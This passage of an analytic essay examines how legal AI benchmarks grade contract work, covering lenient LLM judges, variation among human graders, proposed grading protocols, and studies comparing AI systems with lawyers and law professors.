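The European study's best result, from Llama 3.1 70B, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71, which is consistent with anything from almost no agreement to good agreement. Showing the judges examples of the expert's decisions helped one model and made Llama slightly worse. All three judges were older open models, and newer ones might do better.

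### How a lenient judge can keep the ranking

Suppose three systems each write a memo on the game company's contracts, and a lawyer and an LLM judge grade the memos against the same 20 criteria. The LLM passes everything the lawyer passes, but also half of what the lawyer fails.

| | Lawyer's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| System B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
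| System C | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

The lawyer and the language model rank the systems in the same order, so a firm that wants only the best system can use either grader. The choice of grader matters if the firm is checking whether a memo meets at least 75% of the criteria, because only System A passes under the lawyer's grading, while System B also passes under the model's. The gap between the best and worst systems also looks half as large in the model's grades.

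In the example, the two graders agree on 48 of the 60 marks, or 80%, with a kappa of 0.55, both close to *LexRubric*'s figures. Yet the judge passes 12 of the 24 criteria that the lawyer fails, and fails none that the lawyer passes. *LexRubric*'s judge could therefore be lenient too. Counting its errors in each direction would show whether it is.

Nagl and colleagues had six judges mark the same work by 12 AI systems. The strictest judge passed 58% of the solutions and the most lenient, Qwen3.5-397B, passed 88%. The other five judges' rankings of the systems still correlated with the main judge's at 0.92 to 0.97. Five of the 12 systems averaged below the pass mark of 50 under the main judge, but none did under Qwen.

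Averaging the six judges' marks would not have solved this. On work by models, the judges' marks ranged from about half a point below the blind reviewers' average to 18 points above it, and the average across all six would have been about eight points too high. On work by people it would have been less than three points too high, so a comparison between people and models would have favoured the models.

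*LexRubric* also found that rankings were more stable than scores. Its main judge gave DeepSeek-R1 59.5%, while another judge, Kimi K2.6, gave it 46.6%, but both ranked it 13th of 18. Three alternative judges agreed with the main one about which model was better in about 99% of all pairs, while the human experts agreed with it in 90%. The comparison somewhat favors the judges because the experts ranked only six models, whereas the judges ranked 18, including four so weak that every judge put them in the bottom four places. More than a third of the judges' pairs included one of those four and a stronger model.

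A lenient grader can also change how models rank. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models had to write a judgment, which the official examining committee marked out of 100. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments using criteria taken from official documents and a correct analysis of the case.

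| | Committee | GPT-4o as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 51 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 77 |

With a pass mark of 50 points, the committee failed all three models and the language-model judge passed all three. The judge also ranked Claude above GPT-4.1. Subtracting a fixed number from the judge's marks would not correct them, because the judge inflated the mark for the weakest judgment the most. The committee and the judge nearly agreed on language and style, which counted for only 10 points. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave every model 0 out of 30 and the judge gave every model 28. The committee gave zeros partly because the models cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions.

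This result comes from one exam with three submissions, graded by a model that is now well out of date. The criteria were also broad, since asking whether a judgment uses "existing, necessary and applicable laws" leaves much more to the grader's discretion than asking whether it applies a particular named article. But the result shows that a model can be given the correct analysis and still miss errors that experts consider disqualifying.

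### What contract benchmarks report about their judges

A grader that works on exams may not work on contracts, where a missing exception or the word "consent" can decide the matter. Enguehard and colleagues developed their grader at the contract software company Robin AI. They report that it substantially outperformed other automatic methods on part of LegalBench and on private legal data. That is a reason to prefer it to those methods, but a senior lawyer would still need to know how often it passes answers they would reject. The researchers have released the separate assertions for the LegalBench part, so other lawyers can mark them and compare the results.

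*LexRubric* lists the legal part of Scale AI's PRBench as 500 English questions for professionals, with criteria that each test a single requirement. The questions cover legal skills generally, so an average agreement rate for the benchmark's judge could hide poor marking of contract questions.

Vendors' benchmarks are closer to contract review. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) compares the company's own product with general models on 21 guidelines, such as whether a non-disclosure agreement defines the purpose of the disclosure. An LLM judge picked the better of two reviews without being told which system wrote each. LegalOn ran each of the 3,282 comparisons twice, with the order reversed, and counted a win only if the judge picked the same system both times. This keeps the common tendency of judges to favour the first answer from deciding a win.

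When the judge had a clear preference, it chose LegalOn's review 1.8 times as often as the review by Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest general model in the test. LegalOn concludes that general models fail at worrying rates, but preferences cannot establish a failure rate. Both reviews might correctly find that a contract meets a guideline, and the judge might still prefer one for its explanation, since the judging criteria included evidence and reasoning.

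Each guideline has a yes-or-no answer, so lawyers could have written an answer key. LegalOn mentions no such key, and without one the judge itself has to interpret the contract, which could easily go wrong. For example, one lease guideline requires that the tenant be free to transfer the lease without anyone's consent, which suits a tenant. The page then warns that a mistaken review could leave the tenant free to do this, a warning that suits a landlord. A judge that took the wrong side could prefer the wrong review whichever order the reviews were shown in.

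LegalOn also had legal experts check a sample of the verdicts and reports "strong alignment", but gives no rate of agreement. The studies by Narayanan and Singh and by Yadav and Gurugubelli also give no rate of agreement.

### Lawyers as graders

Human marks are the usual standard for an LLM judge, but they vary too. In a German study by Hufeld, described by Nagl and colleagues, 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average. The three blind reviewers in *BenGER* were 5.2 points apart, which Nagl and colleagues consider comparable. But this gap normally grows with the number of graders. If marks follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 1.7 standard deviations for three graders and 3.9 for 23. By that measure, the *BenGER* reviewers differed almost twice as much as Hufeld's graders.

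Averaging the scores of more graders makes the result more reliable. A single *BenGER* reviewer had a reliability of 0.63 across all 45 solutions. By the formula given earlier for Cronbach's alpha, the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.84, and the average of six would have 0.91. When only one lawyer checks a benchmark's language-model judge, disagreement caused by the lawyer's inconsistency may therefore look like the model's error.

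A model's agreement with human graders is evidence that it meets senior lawyers' standards only to the extent that those graders do. Nagl and colleagues describe their blind reviewers as roughly at the level of law students around the first state exam. Showing that a model can replace one of them does not show that it can replace a partner. The Polish committee consisted of experienced members of the chamber and judges, and the model's marks were furthest from the human ones in that comparison. The older model and the broad criteria may explain much of that difference.

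Blinding keeps graders from marking a machine's work more harshly or more generously because of what they expect. The Polish committee almost certainly knew it was reading AI output, since the experiment took place after the real candidates' exam and staff could watch it live. The committee based its low marks on specific errors, so prejudice is unlikely to explain them. Even so, its comments seem to contradict each other. According to Karp and colleagues' summary, Claude lost credit for naming a panel of one member instead of three, and GPT-4.1 lost credit for naming several members when the same case required one. Either the committee or the summary must be wrong about one of them.

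Someone who wrote a rubric knows what each criterion was meant to catch, but may grade by what they meant instead of what the rubric says, or undervalue a good answer that takes an approach they didn't expect. Nagl and colleagues therefore had each task's author mark the solutions separately and left those marks out of the agreement figures. Two task authors also served as blind reviewers, but only in areas of law where they had not written the tasks.

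None of these studies reports a measure of fatigue, although the workload can be heavy. Each of *LexRubric*'s three experts decided about 5,700 criteria. For each question, an expert scored six answers, which took about 114 decisions and cost about $1.50. At ten seconds per decision, that is 19 minutes of work for less than $5 an hour. Some of the experts' disagreements with the judge may come from hurried marking. By contrast, Namazov and colleagues say their expert study of ten cases cost thousands of euros, which is why they did not make it larger.

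An LLM judge does not tire, and it can grade consistently. When Nagl and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini grade the same model-written work three times, its marks had a standard deviation of only 3.45 points. But a consistent judge can repeat the same mistake thousands of times on a large benchmark.

### What a credible grading protocol would report

For a contract benchmark, at least three senior lawyers who did not write the rubric should mark the same sample of answers, without knowing which system or person wrote them. They need to practise first. For example, the legal experts who wrote the guidelines for Namazov and colleagues labelled twelve pilot decisions in four rounds, discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines. To detect fatigue, the organisers could repeat some early answers at the end without telling the lawyers, and report how often each lawyer changed a mark.

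The published results should give the lawyers' agreement with each other and the model judge's agreement with them, both corrected for chance and with margins of error. They should also state how often the judge passes what the lawyers fail, and the reverse, with separate figures for criteria whose failure would make a senior lawyer return the work. They should report agreement on the ranking of systems separately. Other researchers also need the judge's exact version, instructions and input, and the variation between repeated runs, because a new version can shift every score.

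The sample has to be larger than most of those above. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of the criteria that lawyers fail, the lawyers need about 138 failed criteria to estimate this rate to within five percentage points. If the tested system meets 94% of its criteria, a random sample needs about 2,300 criteria to contain that many failures, or roughly 40 memos with 57 criteria each. At one minute per criterion and $500 an hour, it would cost about $57,500 to have three lawyers each grade the whole sample.

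The organisers could reduce the cost by sampling more heavily where the model judges disagree and adjusting the results for the uneven sampling. But the lawyers would still have to mark some criteria that every judge passed, because an error that all the judges share produces no disagreement.

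## Whether benchmark scores show junior-level work

Even a reliable grader cannot show that a system works at a junior's level unless juniors have done the same task. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that most of the models perform at a level comparable to junior legal assistants, but in their discussion they make that comparison only for the top proprietary models. The broader claim is hard to believe because 14 of the 19 models had an F1 below 0.5. Two scored below 0.1, which Liu and colleagues call near-total failure.

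Neither claim is based on measurements of people. The models were prompted to act as junior legal assistants in a law firm, but no junior answered the questions. A junior might not score highly either, since ContractEval gives no credit for copying 36 of a label's 40 words. The juniors in *Better Call GPT* scored 0.667 for locating passages, close to GPT 4.1 mini's 0.644 on ContractEval. That similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the juniors had different contracts, a playbook and a different scoring rule.

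For a fair comparison, juniors would review ContractEval's contracts with the same instructions and time limit as the models, and the organisers would score both against the same answer key. Either both would receive CUAD's 100 pages of labelling rules or neither would. The time limit hardly matters to a model that finishes in minutes, but juniors given an hour for a long contract would have to skim, and given a week they would probably review it more thoroughly than any client would pay for. The organisers should therefore base the limit on the time firms allow. Senior lawyers would then review the answers in a uniform format, without knowing who or what wrote them, because an answer can match the key and still be of little use.

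### Lawyers' scores in the Vals Legal AI Report

The Vals Legal AI Report, published by Vals AI in February 2025, tested both lawyers and AI products on seven tasks. Law firms supplied the questions, documents and model answers. Cognia Law, which provides outsourced legal services, recruited lawyers to answer the same questions from the same instructions as the AI products. The lawyers had two weeks, worked without generative AI and did not know they were taking part in a study.

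| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Summaries | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Redlining | 79.7% | 65.0% or 59.4% (Harvey) |
| Transcript analysis | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Research in US company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

These products are now nearly two years old, so their scores have dated more than the lawyers' scores. Vals AI wanted "average" lawyers with suitable skills, who are not necessarily junior.

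Data extraction is the closest of the seven tasks to ContractEval's. Vals AI counts Harvey's 75.1% as a win over the lawyers, but each score has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The 4-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points, so the test does not establish which was better.

The examples suggest that the lawyers and the products had different weaknesses. One question asked for "most favored nation" clauses, which promise a customer terms at least as good as anyone else's. The document never used the term, but the lawyers and CoCounsel recognised such a promise in a sentence about access to staff. The other three products missed it. On a question that required 40 details from three credit agreements, however, the lawyers got 39.2% right and CoCounsel got 61.7%.

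Redlining was one of two tasks on which the lawyers beat every product. The report gives Harvey's score as 65.0% in its results table and 59.4% in the text. The lower score is probably right, because it corresponds to 41 of the task's 69 checks, and no whole number of checks gives 65.0%. On the most complex questions, the products usually inserted the standard text as a clause instead of carefully adapting the existing one. In one example, the lawyers easily found the only new paragraph in a marked-up licence, while Harvey listed it among many changes that nobody had made. Vals AI tested the general assistants of Harvey and Vincent AI, not their dedicated redlining features, which might have done better.

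On other tasks, the lawyers lost marks for short answers. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, they correctly said yes but didn't mention that in some circumstances the other party first had time to fix the problem. A senior lawyer would want to know that. The lawyers scored lowest on summaries, but their brevity there is harder to fault because nobody had told them who would read the summaries or why.

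A language model marked the responses, and Vals AI then reviewed the failing marks. This review could correct unfair fails but not undeserved passes. Vendors could also withdraw from a task before publication, and three did. If they tended to withdraw where they expected poor results, the published scores overstate how well AI products in general perform.

In Vals AI's follow-up report on legal research, *VLAIR* (October 2025), the four AI products scored between 74% and 78% on about 200 questions of US law, and lawyers from a US firm scored 69%. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer for accuracy, sources and presentation, without knowing who or what had written it. This is better evidence than the first report's because people did the grading, but the task was finding and explaining the law, not reviewing contracts.

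In the follow-up, the lawyers had the lowest average but fewer answers that scored zero, which matters to anyone who supervises such work. Suppose two assistants each average 75% over four questions. One gets every answer three-quarters right, while the other gives three perfect answers and one that is entirely wrong. A senior lawyer has to make small additions to each of the first assistant's answers, but has to find the second assistant's wrong answer among the good ones. A system that matches a junior's average therefore cannot necessarily replace the junior under the same supervision.

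### Blind comparisons with experienced professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models from OpenAI and other companies with professionals in 44 occupations, including law. The professionals had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. They created tasks from their own work and supplied a finished product for each. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled work from the human and the model, taking over an hour per comparison. A model that ties in this test has matched an experienced professional, which is a higher standard than the junior assistant in ContractEval.

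Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. These percentages count it as half an agreement when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders picking winners at random would agree 50% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence and only an average over many comparisons is informative.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI reported no result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

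These figures cover all 44 occupations. The comparisons use only five tasks per occupation, so each task is worth 20 percentage points of any score for lawyers alone. A model could do very well overall while doing badly on contracts.

The tasks also have unusually complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. A junior lawyer working on the game company's sale might get only a two-line email, but could ask whether the buyer wants shares or assets.

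Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review again the work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. The experts rated about 3% of it catastrophic and another 26% or so bad, and they thought 23% was better than the human's. That leaves about half as acceptable but weaker. A supervisor might have used much of this work after some correction. A memo can also win a comparison and still be unusable, if the other one is worse.

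### Law professors' preferences

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026) compared short explanations of contract law by professors and AI. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools wrote questions that a first-year student might ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product with access to the professors' shared textbook, answered the same questions. The professors then made 2,918 choices between two unlabelled answers, each time picking the one they would rather give to a student.

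The professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's 75.33% of the time, and all 16 preferred AI more often than not. On average, they flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of professors' answers as harmful to learning. But the rate for individual professors' answers ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%, and the lowest was below that of either AI system.

The professors do not seem to have preferred the AI answers mainly for their style. Longer answers tended to win, but length, clarity and similar features explained only part of the AI systems' advantage. Professors who judged the same pair also agreed more often than a shared liking for AI answers would explain. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the models met a professional standard the professors shared. This is good evidence that a model can explain a rule of contract law at least as well as most of these professors could under the same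 conditions.

The conditions were far from legal practice, however. Professors were asked to spend no more than about three minutes writing an answer and to do no research. That is realistic for a conversation after class, but a lawyer advising on the engine licence would read the contract and check the governing law. Nobody in the study had to search a long contract or protect a client. Answers were classed as "harmful" if they were bad for a student's learning, rather than if they were likely to cost a buyer money.

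A good answer for a student may also be a poor one for a client. If a student asks whether the words "by operation of law" cover a merger, the professor might set out both arguments and leave the question open. The technology company needs to know what this licence requires and whether to contact the licensor before closing, so a senior lawyer could admire the professor's answer and still want it revised for the company.

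### Short questions and whole assignments

On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's ranking for *LegalBench* with 88.56%, and Gemini 4 Argon was third with 88.30%. In November, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's ranking for Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark but completed only 27.1% of the assignments. One could conclude that models can handle short legal questions but not a junior's whole assignment.

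Much of the gap comes from all-pass grading, since Gemini met 96.3% of the criteria on Harvey's assignments, higher than its LegalBench score. There was a similar gap on BigLaw Bench, another of Harvey's tests, where Blockchain News reports that GPT-5.5 scored 91.7% overall but got a perfect score on only 43% of the tasks.

Length makes the rule harsher. Suppose an assignment consisted of ten separate questions, each as hard for Gemini as an average LegalBench question, and the model had to get all of them right. If its errors were independent, its chance of success would be:

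0.883^10 ≈ 0.29

That figure is close to the 27.1% on Harvey's benchmark, even though this imaginary assignment contains no tasks harder than those in LegalBench. The two published scores alone therefore do not show that models lose track of what they are doing in long work.

Length itself may still make tasks harder for models. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. Experts compared the work in the same way at every length, so all-pass grading cannot explain the decline. But the longer tasks may have differed in other ways, such as occupation or file type.

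An experiment could separate the effect of an assignment's length from the effect of the scoring rule. A system would answer ten questions about one contract, first one at a time and then as a single assignment. The organisers would score both versions by the share of correct answers and by the all-pass rule, which gives credit only if every answer is correct. The length would explain the gap if the share of correct answers fell in the single assignment, and the scoring rule would explain it if the share stayed the same.

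LegalBench has also become a poor guide to progress. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scores 84.32%, about four points below the current leader. On Harvey's benchmark, by contrast, the best completion rate nearly quadrupled between May and November 2026. The choice of tasks can also lower scores sharply. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on frontier-level tasks in 11 fields, including law, and the best model at the start of November scored 12%. None of these percentages measures the share of a junior's job that a model can do.

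### What supervising lawyers accept

Patwardhan and colleagues offer a simple way to calculate whether a model saves time. A person reviews the model's work, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole task again. If M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time a person needs for the task and w the chance that the reviewer accepts the work, the expected time is:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

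In GDPval, experts took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 minutes to review a model's output, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to complete a task. If an expert has to redo rejected work, a model like this saves time only when the reviewer accepts more than about 28% of its output. At an acceptance rate of 80%, the total time would fall by about half.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not measure acceptance, so they used the model's win rate against the human's work for w. This is a rough substitute, because in their second look at GPT-5's losses, experts considered about half of the work acceptable. The formula also ignores partial corrections and, as they acknowledge, the consequences of catastrophic mistakes. If a supervisor accepts a review that omits the engine licence, the formula counts it as a success.

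The legal studies in this section did not record what a supervising lawyer did with the work, and evidence from elsewhere is thin. Alexander (2026), in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, says there is a consistent, measurable gap between performance on traditional benchmarks, such as clause extraction, and performance on real legal work. He works for Thomson Reuters, which sells the legal AI assistant CoCounsel, and was introducing the company's own benchmark. Outside law, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. This result covers only one employer's research work.

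A study of whether senior lawyers would accept contract reviews could start with the fair comparison described above and add a client. Juniors and AI systems would review the same contracts for the game company's buyer, with the same description of the deal. Each could send one list of questions before finishing, because a good junior would ask about a missing schedule. Senior lawyers would receive the reviews in a uniform format and decide whether to accept, correct or return each one, recording their reasons, every correction and the time spent. Each senior lawyer would see work from both juniors and AI systems, so that one lawyer's strictness would affect both equally.

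Other senior lawyers would read a random sample of the contracts in full, without seeing the reviews, to count the serious omissions that this group had missed.

The organisers would then score the same reviews by ContractEval's rules and by a rubric, and check whether higher scores went with more acceptances, less correction time and fewer serious omissions. They would have to do this separately for juniors and for systems, because a high score might be a good sign in a junior's work but mean little for a system that earns it by quoting far too much text.

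Such a study would need to be fairly large. If seniors accepted 80% of the juniors' reviews and 70% of a system's, the organisers would need about 290 reviews from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Law firms that already use these systems could collect records of corrections much more cheaply. But their lawyers know which work comes from a machine, and firms probably use the systems mostly for work they expect the systems to do well, so the acceptance rates would not show how the systems compare with juniors on the same contracts.
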